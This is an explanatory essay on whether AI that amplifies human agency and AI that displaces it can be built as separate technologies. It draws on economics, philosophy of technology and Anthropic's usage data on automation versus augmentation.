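# Are AI that amplifies human agency and AI that displaces it separate technologies?

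## What would it mean for the two kinds of AI to be separate technologies?

AI can increase what people are able to decide and bring about. It can also take over the deciding and acting, leaving people with less influence on outcomes. Many proposals for keeping people in charge of their future ask developers to build AI that amplifies human agency rather than displaces it, which assumes that they can make one kind without the other. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces the contrast to the early years of computing. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop aimed to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, while J.C.R. Licklider hoped to couple human brains and computers closely and Douglas Engelbart worked on tools for "augmenting human intellect". The two camps worked separately until recently.

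An example from aircraft maintenance shows why it is hard to say whether the two kinds of AI are still separate technologies. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes three hypothetical AI tools that an airline might buy for its maintenance technicians.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones, and laser and heat sensors. Its software directs the wearer step by step. The wearer only needs to understand basic tools and be willing to follow directions, and the developers hope to eventually replace the wearer with a robot. The AMT Assistant works with a trained technician, who uploads diagnostic data, photographs and field notes. The software asks further questions, recommends tests and procedures, and fills in the paperwork. AMT Liftoff lets technicians practise on simulated spacecraft and then supports them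 on real ones, so that they can move into a growing trade.

All three help keep aircraft or spacecraft in working order, but they affect the technician's expertise differently. The economists expect the Automator to lower technicians' pay even if airlines hire more of them, because it cheaply supplies the knowledge that made technicians scarce. They add that it would benefit some people who now do worse-paid work by opening the trade to them. The Assistant extends what a technician knows how to do, though it also lets novices compete with experienced technicians. Under the economists' five categories of technological change, only Liftoff counts as unequivocally good for workers, because it prepares people for jobs that almost nobody holds yet.

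Acemoglu and his co-authors introduce the three tools as "different approaches to using AI", a phrase that could apply whether or not the AI inside them differs.

### Could one model sit under all three?

A general model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. There is direct evidence that such a model would be enough for at least the imaginary AMT Assistant. The aircraft maker Textron Aviation gives its mechanics an assistant called TAMI, which runs on Azure OpenAI Service, a cloud service that provides access to OpenAI's general models. Microsoft, which sells the service, says troubleshooting that used to take up to 20 minutes now takes one or two. Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant, which Acemoglu and colleagues describe as akin to their AMT Assistant, also uses a large language model.

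The economists offer no real-world counterpart to the Automator, so the case there rests on inference, though the inference seems fairly strong. The Automator has to match symptoms to faults and faults to procedures to direct an untrained person to the right repair, and the Assistant has to do the same to give good advice. The Automator also requires sensors, a way of issuing orders and an airline willing to hire people without training. Liftoff adds simulations and data about spacecraft. A developer could supply most of this around a general model without building a new one.

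Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool must perform almost flawlessly almost all the time, whereas a collaboration tool can be useful while far from infallible, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without diagnosing anyone. A given model might therefore be reliable enough for the Assistant but not for the Automator, which is a reason to consider them separate technologies. But this difference is one of degree, and a developer who makes the model more reliable for the Assistant also brings the Automator closer.

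### Where a difference could lie

AI that amplifies human agency and AI that displaces it could differ at five levels: the general model, its fine-tuned version, the product, the deployment and the economy. If both use the same general model, any difference must enter at one of the other four levels.

A long, expensive first stage of training produces the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, and a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields.

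Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A developer might train a general model further on many X-ray images, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. In principle, a developer could also reward a model for leaving people better able to decide for themselves. This would change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so in one sense the result would be a different artifact.

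A product is what people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. A product may include a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permission to act. A model in a scaffold that carries out many steps towards a goal without approval at each step is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on the world around them, and reports that their deployment and autonomy rose sharply during 2025. Because the scaffold holds the permissions, the same model can wait for a technician's approval in one product and order spare parts unprompted in another.

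Products also have default behaviors, which can be changed through settings or instructions. A maintenance tool could by default ask for the technician's diagnosis before showing the software's, or it could print a finished work order. Switching between the two may not require retraining the model.

Deployment is how an organisation uses the product, including who has access to it, who may overrule it, and what happens to an employee who does. The next level is the economy, where many deployments together affect wages, jobs and the distribution of influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is hard to predict whether a given system will displace workers or complement them, because that depends on how firms deploy it and how labour markets respond.

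Two systems can differ at one level and be the same at the level beneath it. Two products can treat their users in opposite ways while sharing a model, and two airlines can use the same product in opposite ways. The levels also differ in who can influence them. Elmqvist and colleagues, who want workers and communities to help design AI, concentrate on systems that developers adapt from general models. Training a general model can cost more than a billion dollars, and they judge that no community process could overcome the barriers of capital and scale.

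### Why automation and displacement come apart

Agency is a person's or group's capacity to form aims, make decisions and bring about outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more narrowly, as the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices, and uses a separate term, "authenticity", for whether a person's values are their own. The wider definition suits this question better because, under the narrow one, software that quietly shaped what its users wanted and then carried out their wishes would not reduce their agency.

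Economists more often speak of automation, in which a machine takes over a person's task, and augmentation, in which a tool makes a person more effective at a task they still perform. Automation is not the same as displacing human agency, nor is augmentation the same as amplifying it.

A dishwasher automates a task completely, but its owner still decides when the dishes get washed and has more time for other things. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude, suggests that automating simple tasks can similarly enhance people's capabilities when those tasks are part of a larger piece of work that people direct. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) draws a similar conclusion from three case studies, in which machines gathered and summarised information and people still made the choices that called for ethical judgement.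 It claims that automation strengthens human agency if "correctly thought out". That condition makes the claim nearly true by definition, but the cases do show that people can keep making the decisions when a machine takes over a task.

Augmentation, as economists define it, can also leave a worker with less agency. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, the writer Cory Doctorow describes people whose employers make them assist a dominant machine, such as a programmer who must review impossible amounts of AI-written code. In an interview for Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble*, Doctorow contrasts this "reverse centaur" with the ordinary centaur, a person augmented by technology, as a driver is by a car. The programmer still performs the task and may well get through more code than before, so this counts as augmentation by the economists' definition, even though the machine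 determines the pace and content of the work.

Assistance can also weaken the ability it supports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after AI support was introduced. They were presumably more effective with the tool than without it, but would be less capable than before if it failed.

A finer scale does not remove the problem. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of American occupations, replaces the two categories with a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 a task needs no human involvement, at H3 the person and the AI agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. Tasks at H1 and H2 suit automation, and tasks at H3 and above suit augmentation. The scale is a sensible measure of how much a task needs people, but it does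 not measure how much control they have. A warehouse worker who picks whatever item a headset names could rank near the top because nothing would leave the shelf without them, even though they decide almost nothing.

### Who selects the action, and who sets the procedure

Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, come closer to the question of control. They study "conjoined agency", in which people and technology share the capacity to direct an organisation's routines. They look at two decisions, what to do (action selection) and how to do it (protocol development). Either a person or the technology can make each decision, which gives four forms. The aircraft examples below illustrate the scheme.

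| Form in Murray and colleagues' scheme | Who selects the action | Who sets the procedure | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | Person | Person | A technician steers a camera drone around a fuselage to look for dents |
| Augmenting | Person | Technology | The AMT Assistant works out a sequence of tests, and the technician decides whether to run it |
| Arresting | Technology | Person | Software grounds an aircraft when a reading passes a limit that engineers chose |
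| Automating | Technology | Technology | The Automator works out the repair and directs each step of it |

In this scheme, whether an arrangement counts as "automating" depends on who makes the decisions, not who does the physical labour. A person wearing the Automator's hard hat is part of an automating arrangement even though they turn every screw by hand. A dishwasher is far from automating in this sense, because its owner picks the programme and presses the button.

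Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues (2022), in *Human augmentation, not replacement*, simplify the scheme further. They hold that an interaction with a machine can empower people when the person selects the action and mechanizes them when the technology selects it. This puts the AMT Assistant and the Automator on opposite sides, as expected. They also conclude that the threat comes from how people implement a technology, not from the technology itself, which would place the difference mostly in deployment.

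The reading is useful but somewhat too neat. A fire sprinkler selects an action under a procedure that people set, yet it does not seem to mechanize anyone in the building. Whether a system mechanizes people seems to depend on whether those affected had reason to keep the decision for themselves. The scheme also cannot distinguish the Assistant from Liftoff, because the technician makes the final decision with both, although the economists rate them differently for their effect on other workers.

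A larger difficulty is that a person can have formal control over a decision without really making it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A technician who approves every recommendation because disagreeing means filling in another form has only formally selected the action. An airline could go further and require technicians to follow the Assistant's advice. The Assistant would then occupy the same place in the table as the Automator, without any change to its code.

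### Three tests of separability

Whether amplifying and displacing AI are separate technologies depends on what "separate" means. Three tests cover most of what people could mean by it, and two technologies that pass any one of them are separable to that extent.

The two kinds of AI pass the inspection test if someone could tell them apart by examining them, without watching how anyone uses them. The aircraft tools would probably pass as products, because a hard hat that issues instructions looks and behaves differently from an application that answers questions. If both products run on the same general model, they fail at the level of the model, because there is only one to inspect. Inspecting a product also wouldn't reveal an airline's rule about whether its staff must obey it.

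The progress test is whether developers can advance one kind of AI without advancing the other. A spillover occurs when work meant to advance amplifying AI also advances displacing AI. Better diagnosis in the Assistant would spill over to the Automator almost entirely. Better teaching exercises in Liftoff might hardly spill over, since the Automator's wearer has nothing to learn. Even that is uncertain, because a training simulator would produce many records of how skilled people solve problems, and such records can be used to train a model. Schneider Electric, for example, trained its assistant on reports that engineers had written during their ordinary work.

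Under the conversion test, the two kinds of AI are separate technologies if turning one into the other is costly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, but it also cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model. Those researchers were transferring skills between models, not changing how a model treats its users, so their work only suggests that redirecting an expensive system may cost very little.

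Conversion may also be difficult partly for legal reasons, and the law can keep two uses separate even when the same software could serve both. In the United States, a technician without a certificate must work under a certified mechanic. An airline that wanted to turn its Assistant into an Automator and staff its hangars with untrained people would therefore run into federal rules before any programming problem.

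The answers can differ from test to test. A laboratory can tell uranium for reactors from uranium for bombs by measuring the share of one isotope, so the two pass the inspection test. They fail the progress test because better centrifuges make both easier to produce. Similarly, an AI model fine-tuned by its developer to support people's judgement might be easy to recognise by its behaviour and just as easy for a customer to retrain.

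Which test matters depends on what someone hopes to do. A regulator who wanted to permit amplifying AI and restrict displacing AI would need the inspection test to hold, because an inspector must be able to tell the two apart. A foundation that funds research into amplifying tools has more interest in the progress test, because a large spillover would mean its money also speeds up displacing AI. The conversion test is probably the most important of the three for a developer who publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download and retrain them.

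### What depends on the answer

The question matters most to people who take seriously the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. It reasons that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to function. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, funded mostly by people's earnings, makes up around 70%.

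If AI takes over the work, both supports weaken together. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often true of states funded by oil. Firms that gain from replacing people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. At each step, a company or ministry that keeps people involved risks losing out to one that does not. The authors think this process would end with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

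This argument about incentives depends largely on whether AI becomes a better substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that it will in most cases, because they consider AI less trustworthy as an independent actor than as a collaborator. However, they limit part of that judgement to the present, and it holds only as long as AI remains unreliable.

Kulveit and colleagues include among their open research questions how to distinguish beneficial augmentation of human capabilities from problematic displacement of human influence. In their view, this is hard because society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does exactly what its local instructions require. Someone who examined each system separately could approve them all and miss the drift. Most of the measures they propose therefore concern the economy and the state, such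 as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the part AI plays in forming policy.

Kulveit and colleagues also don't treat all AI that acts in a person's place as displacing that person. They suggest strengthening human influence with AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests and keep pace with competitors who use AI. Such a delegate would make many decisions that the person it represents never sees. Kulveit and colleagues count it as a gain in human influence if it represents that person's interests faithfully, which is hard to establish by looking at the delegate alone.

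## Can a tool favour one use, or does only the user decide?

Many people would say that the aircraft tools cannot differ in any way that matters, because technology is neutral and only its users do good or harm. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) collects several versions of this idea. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which someone can use to build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry observes that GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles, now helps deliver pizzas. If this idea is right, agency-amplifying AI is only a way of using AI, not a kind of AI that someone could build.

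### The neutrality thesis

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality of technology in a 2014 article, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". As Miller reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Pitt holds that an artifact embodies values in an interesting sense only if someone can identify them by examining it, and he thinks nobody can. He concludes that artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in the trivial sense that every human decision reflects somebody's values. His example is a set of plans for a low bridge, which give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed. Pitt sees no principled way to call one of those numbers a human value and the other mere engineering.

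The strongest form of the thesis, as Heyndels states it, is that no artifact can embody moral values. A single possible counterexample would refute this, but it would show only that some artifacts favour certain ends, and a general-purpose AI model might not be one of them.

Heyndels objects that Pitt describes a bridge as if it were only bricks and stone. A description of a hammer's mass and shape leaves out whether it is a bad hammer. A proper description of an artifact has to include its function, and researchers can find evidence of that function. Historians can find out what designers intended, and other researchers can find effects that nobody intended, as when a camera tracks white faces but not black ones.

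Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. One of Miller's examples is the bars across city benches that stop homeless people from sleeping there. A council could reply that the bars double as armrests, so the verdict depends on how readily one accepts other justifications. Miller also cites Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in Nazi death camps, whose features are harder to justify in other ways. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep one person's ashes apart from another's. An engineer could distinguish them from the furnaces of an ordinary crematorium, even though both rely on the same physical process.

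Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, defend a more modest kind of neutrality. They accept that artifacts sometimes affect how we should judge an action, but deny that artifacts can be moral agents or bear responsibility. A path through an Alpine valley may promote one way of crossing it, they point out, but the path has no intentions. This seems right, and it is compatible with a tool making one use easier, as the path does for one route.

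AI does not fully fit the comparison with hammers and paths. An essay on neutrality published by IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, notes that autonomous weapons can kill people by themselves. A person has to swing a hammer each time it is used, but the user of an AI agent may choose a goal and never see most of the steps.

### How a design can settle a dispute

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, makes two claims about technology and power that need different evidence. The more modest claim is that a device's design or arrangement can settle an issue in a community.

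Winner's famous example is about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner, drawing on Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, says that Moses had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses and the poor and Black people who depended on them. Heyndels notes that later writers, including Bernward Joerges in 1999, have disputed the evidence. Heyndels also argues that the example counts against the strong neutrality thesis even if it is historically inaccurate, because the thesis rules out even possible cases. That is fair, but a hypothetical case doesn't show how often designs actually work this way.

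Winner also gives cases that don't depend on Moses. In one, Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 in the mid-1880s on pneumatic moulding machines for a factory in Chicago. Unskilled workers could run them, but the castings were worse and cost more than before. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time McCormick had used them to break the skilled moulders' union, as he intended. This shows that an employer may pay extra to displace people. It is weaker evidence about the machines' design, since another owner might have bought them just to make castings.

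The mechanical tomato harvester is a better example of a design that favoured one outcome, though nobody seems to have planned it. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine's size and price largely determined who could use it, and small farmers who could not afford it had no chance to use it differently.

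Two designs for automated machine tools, studied by the historian David Noble and described by Winner, are the closest parallel to two AI products built on one model. In a record/playback system, a machinist makes a part once and the machine repeats the recorded movements. Under numerical control, the machine follows a program that someone can write away from the shop floor. The two designs used similar basic electronic and mechanical components, but the choice between them mattered a great deal for the balance of power between managers and machinists.

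Winner thinks people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Later, equipment, investment and habit make the choice hard to reverse. If this holds for AI products, a design that would be easy to change today could become hard to change once companies have reorganised around it.

### Can a technology require a form of power?

Winner's bolder claim is that some technologies are political by nature, so choosing them means choosing a particular kind of authority. In the stronger version of this claim, a technology *requires* certain social relations to work at all, while in the weaker version it is only *strongly compatible* with them.

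The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires a particular form of authority. Something so lethal needs a rigid chain of command, whether in a democracy or a dictatorship. Friedrich Engels made a similar argument about cotton mills, where workers had to keep to the hours set by the steam engine. Advocates of solar power usually make the weaker claim that small, scattered installations suit a democratic society, without saying that solar power requires democracy.

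Winner also separates relations inside a technical system from relations in the society around it. The people who handle the bomb must be obedient, but a democracy can try to keep that discipline from spreading. Even a technology's requirements can depend on circumstances. A ship may need one captain and an obedient crew at sea, but only a caretaker at the dock. Winner is also doubtful about solar power and expects its effects to depend on both the hardware and the institutions people build around it.

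General models do not require displacement in this sense, since Textron's mechanics already use one as an assistant. It is harder to say whether general models are strongly compatible with displacement. The cost of training a leading model favours control of it by a few large organisations, but an airline using that model can still leave the repair decision with its technician. Winner expects such mixtures, because one part of a technology can be flexible while another is not. Competition might still gradually push the technician out, but that is a question about the course of technological change and cannot be settled by examining the model's design.

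### Two attempts to sort technologies

Other writers have tried to sort technologies into those that serve people and those that do not, the best-known being the social critic Ivan Illich. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he rejected the hypothesis that machines can replace slaves and called for a different kind of tool. He considered a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose of their own. He argued that tools become manipulative when they grow so complicated that they use people rather than being used by them.

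Illich's distinction applies to more than artifacts, because he used the word "tools" very broadly. It included factories and the systems that produce "education" and "health". A 2022 essay, *Tools for Conviviality: Argument, Insight, Influence*, traces the distinction to his earlier book *Deschooling Society*, which applied it to institutions.

Illich considered the alphabet and the printing press almost ideally convivial, because the materials were cheap, nearly anyone could learn to use them, and third parties could not easily control them. The tape recorder and the camera extended the same possibilities. Yet manipulative institutions had used all these tools for one-way teaching. A manipulative institution can therefore use convivial tools, so we cannot classify institutions by the tools they use.

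Some of Illich's criteria describe the tool itself, such as how cheap it is and how easy it is to learn. Others depend on the setting. A technician whose employer requires the AMT Assistant cannot use it as seldom as they like, however pleasant the software is. Control by third parties is a mixed case. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it overnight, but it cannot do that to a copy on the user's computer, even if the weights are identical.

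In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey instead distinguishes replacing technologies, which make jobs and skills redundant, from enabling technologies, which make people more productive at tasks they already do or create entirely new jobs. A reviewer in City Journal objects that the distinction "makes little sense and proves unsustainable".

The example of the computer partly supports the objection. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, and the machine made that skill redundant. It also let engineers test designs that would have taken far too long to work out by hand, and it created the job of programmer. The same machine was therefore a replacing technology for one worker and an enabling technology for another. Still, the reviewer seems to go too far. Frey's terms don't classify the machine itself, but they make good sense as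 descriptions of what a technology does to a particular group of workers. That may be all Frey needs to argue that replacement around the turn of this century resembled the early Industrial Revolution.

### Use plans and affordances

One account of how artifacts might favour a use without deciding it starts from design. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, argue that designers begin with users' goals and then develop plans for reaching them. A plan is a series of actions, which typically involve handling some artifact. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, adds that designers have to communicate the plan.

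On this account, the AMT Assistant and the Automator differ in design even if they use exactly the same model, because only the Assistant's plan leaves the choice of repair to the technician. A general model on its own comes with a much looser plan, and whoever builds a product around it has to supply most of the rest of the plan.

Users don't have to follow a use plan. Houkes allows for creative use and for people who never read the manual. Peterson and Spahn give the example of the telephone, whose inventor meant it for people who were hard of hearing. Heyndels gives the example of dynamite, which people have used to kill, though by most accounts Alfred Nobel never meant it for that. Heyndels thinks an artifact's main uses can eventually change the values it embodies, whatever its designer intended.

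The concept of an *affordance* helps explain why people follow some plans and ignore others. The term comes from ecological psychology and means an action that a thing makes possible for a particular person in particular circumstances. A staircase affords climbing to someone who can walk, but not to someone in a wheelchair. Affordances vary in strength. A wall across a road leaves almost no choice, while a fountain pen makes it only a little more natural to think a sentence over, because it slows the writer down. A word processor makes it easier to write first and revise afterwards. Neither tool determines how anyone writes, but an office that switched from one to the other would probably notice a change.

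An AI product can have some features that influence its use slightly and others that influence it strongly. Users are less likely to think for themselves if the software shows its diagnosis first, and doing so is nearly pointless if the software orders the part without asking them.

### The dual-use argument

Dual use is the capacity of one technology to serve both wanted and unwanted ends, and it is the basis of what may be the simplest argument against separate technologies:

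1. AI that amplifies people's agency needs certain capabilities, such as diagnosing a fault from sensor readings.
2. AI that displaces people needs the same capabilities.
3. Anyone who has those capabilities can therefore put them to either use.
4. So amplifying AI and displacing AI are not separate technologies.

The first two steps are often true, but the third doesn't follow from them, because a use that needs one capability may need other things too. The Automator, for instance, needs much besides good diagnosis, including a legal way to employ untrained people. Two uses of the same capability can also differ in cost, in the skill they require, and in how easily others can detect them.

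These differences can be large enough to matter for policy. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and it can be used as fuel or to make a bomb. Winner cites Russell Ayres, who warned in 1975 that recycling plutonium as fuel would create pressure for surveillance and for weaker checks on government, because a theft would be so dangerous. If the two uses had been easy to tell apart from a distance, or if a bomb had also needed an ingredient that was very hard to get, there would have been less reason to watch everyone who worked with the fuel.

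The argument is strongest when a tool needs almost no change to go from one use to another. Dynamite meant for a quarry, for example, can kill someone without being altered. But even for dynamite, step four needs more support if "technology" includes the rules and organisations around the artifact, as it does for some of the writers Heyndels discusses. A licensed quarry and a bomb plot may use the same explosive, but they have few of those rules or organisations in common.

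### Encryption under the three tests

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It lets people decide who sees their messages, medical records and bank details. Criminals also use it in ransomware attacks, encrypting a victim's files and demanding payment for the key. The mathematics can be the same in both cases, and the difference is whether the owner of the files or an intruder holds the key. This makes encryption a fairly close analogue of a technology that can both amplify and displace agency.

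The result of the inspection test depends on what the inspector examines. A cipher, the procedure that scrambles the data, looks the same wherever it runs. A complete ransomware program is easier to recognise because it contains code for finding a victim's files and presenting a demand. An inspector could still miss an attack that used only ordinary software.

The progress test also gives a split result. A faster or stronger cipher helps both the hospital and the extortionist, so almost all progress on ciphers for one use carries over to the other. But much of the work on encryption doesn't involve ciphers. Better ways for ordinary people to recover a lost key help owners but are of little use to criminals, who want their victims to have no way to recover anything.

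Turning encryption into ransomware takes very little code. An intruder who already controlled a computer could switch on its built-in disk encryption and keep the key. The hard parts of the crime are breaking in and collecting the money without getting caught, and encryption makes neither much easier. So a government that wanted to stop ransomware without weakening people's privacy would probably do better to focus on break-ins, backups and payments than to restrict encryption.

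The dual-use argument holds for the cipher but not for much of what is built around it. The same could be true of a general model and the products built on it, except that the model itself, unlike a cipher, can favour one kind of use. A cipher does exactly what the program around it specifies, while a general model handles open-ended requests, and its training affects whether it responds with a question, a set of options or the finished work.

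### What is left to evidence

On these arguments, the Assistant and the Automator could be separate technologies even though they run on the same general model, because their design, cost and use plan can differ. But differences between the products don't establish a difference in the model. Miller's test would rarely reveal one either, because nearly every feature of a general model, from its grasp of language to its skill at diagnosis, has an obvious justification besides replacing people or empowering them.

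The arguments can't establish how far a particular model favours one use, or how hard it is to make it favour the other. Winner's harvester favoured large farms because of its price, which anyone could look up. For a general model, somebody has to measure the equivalent facts, and the results may differ between models. These facts include what the model does when a request leaves open whether to help with a task or take it over, how much that changes when a developer rewrites the instructions, and what the change costs.

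## Does one general model do both, and what do defaults and product framing change?

The Economic Index from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is probably the best evidence on whether one set of general models serves both purposes. It appears every few months and draws on large samples of what people ask Claude to do. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model sorts each conversation into one of five modes, based on how the user and the model divided the work. Anthropic groups these modes into automation and augmentation. The examples below use an imaginary aircraft technician as the user.

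| Mode | Anthropic's group | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The technician asks for a finished inspection report and takes what comes back |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The technician asks for a diagnostic script and pastes in each error message until it runs |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The technician and the model work through several versions of a maintenance plan |
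| Learning | Augmentation | The technician asks how a fuel pump works |
| Validation | Augmentation | The technician asks the model to check a diagnosis they have already written |

### One family of models, several products

In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from its chat product in one week of November 2025 and classed 52% as augmentation, 45% as automation and the rest as neither. Companies can also use Claude through an API, which lets their software send requests without anyone typing into a chat window. In a sample of a million API records from the same week, about three-quarters were automation. The directive mode alone made up 64% of API use, against 32% of chats. Anthropic had reported a similar gap in September 2025, with automation at 77% of business use through the API and about half of chat use.

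Customers can choose among the same classes of Claude model through either channel, so most of the difference must come from the tasks, the customers and the software around the model. Some of it may also come from how Anthropic collects the data. Each API record is a single request and response, not linked to earlier ones, so a step in the middle of a long collaboration can look like a fully delegated task.

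The shares also change more over time than one would expect if they were fixed properties of a model. In chat, augmentation led automation by 56% to 41% in January 2025, fell behind by August, and led again in November. Anthropic suggests that new product features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have contributed to the November change. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly to 53% of chats, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

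In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) also reported a sharp drop in automation through the API. The drop is hard to interpret because a large part of the API sample now came from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and splits each job into many small requests. Businesses may have begun to work with Claude more collaboratively, or the sample may just contain more fragments of programming work.

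The newest edition, from June 2026, compares products more directly. Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to Claude's own judgement, from 1 for no autonomy to 5 for extreme autonomy, and compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and with Cowork, an agent for non-programmers. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

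People use the most capable models more often in Claude Code, which could have explained the gap. But among conversations with Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model class, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

That seems right but incomplete, because nobody assigned users to products at random. Someone who wants to hand over a whole job will tend to open the tool made for that, so part of the 0.26 points must reflect who uses Claude Code and why. It hardly matters whether the product or its users account for the difference when asking if the model itself amplifies or displaces agency, because models of the same class worked through a dozen drafts with one writer and wrote the whole post for another.

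### Why another count finds 78.7% augmentation

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) use Anthropic's data and report a much higher share of augmentation, 78.7%, with 21.3% automation. They take this as evidence that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance their work rather than replace it.

Most of the disagreement comes from one row of the table. Jadhav and Danve count feedback loops as augmentation because a person keeps refining the output. Anthropic counts them as automation because the model does the task and the person only reports back on it. Feedback loops make up 32.5% of the interactions Jadhav and Danve analyzed, so Anthropic's grouping would have given them 53.8% automation and nearly the opposite conclusion.

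The grouping doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's figures for November 2025 imply that feedback loops were only about 13% of chats. Jadhav and Danve use patterns for 3,364 separate tasks instead of a sample of conversations, so rare tasks may count for more in their totals, though this is a guess. They also say that Anthropic found about four times as much augmentation as automation, which doesn't match the 56% augmentation and 41% automation Anthropic gives for its first sample. The 78.7% figure is best treated as the share of interactions that were not directive under one way of adding up the data.

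It is not obvious which grouping is better. A programmer who copies error messages back to the model without reading them does little more than relay messages between two machines. An editor who rejects four versions of a speech because none makes the right argument exercises a good deal of judgement. Both could count as feedback loops, so the name of the mode isn't enough to decide whether either person is in charge. That depends on what they contributed in each round.

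### What the modes miss about agency

Anthropic distinguishes automation from autonomy. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, since the user does none of the translating, but it leaves Claude few decisions to make. In Anthropic's data for November 2025, API use was far more automated than chat, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. A company that has Claude sort thousands of invoices may have already decided exactly how to sort them, while someone chatting about a holiday may let Claude pick the country.

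Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This is "augmenting" in Murray and colleagues' scheme, though the Economic Index would count many of these sessions as directive, and therefore as automation. People with more expertise in the subject also got more work out of Claude per instruction, which looks more like a tool extending their skill than replacing it.

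Those who delegate most don't seem to feel they are losing control, either. For the June edition, Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. People with a larger share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and autonomy at work. They also reported learning as much as everyone else. This is weak evidence that delegation is harmless, because enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect more, and because people are poor judges of whether their skills are fading. Anthropic acknowledges that the survey can't rule out that skills are eroding.

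A more basic limit is that the Index covers only the exchange between Claude and whoever is using it. Customer service is common in the API data, including automated help with billing problems. The company's software sends the request, and the employee who used to answer such questions doesn't appear in the record. If a manager spent an afternoon going back and forth with Claude over a plan to close a department, the Index would count that as task iteration, a form of augmentation. That label would accurately describe how the manager used Claude, but it would leave out the effect on the department's employees.

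### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

The modes also don't show whether the user ended up better able to run their own life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *Who's in Charge?*, using Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of their examples, a resident who cares about a local forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the resident's position, the resident has acted against their values, even though they understood the facts and knew what they wanted.

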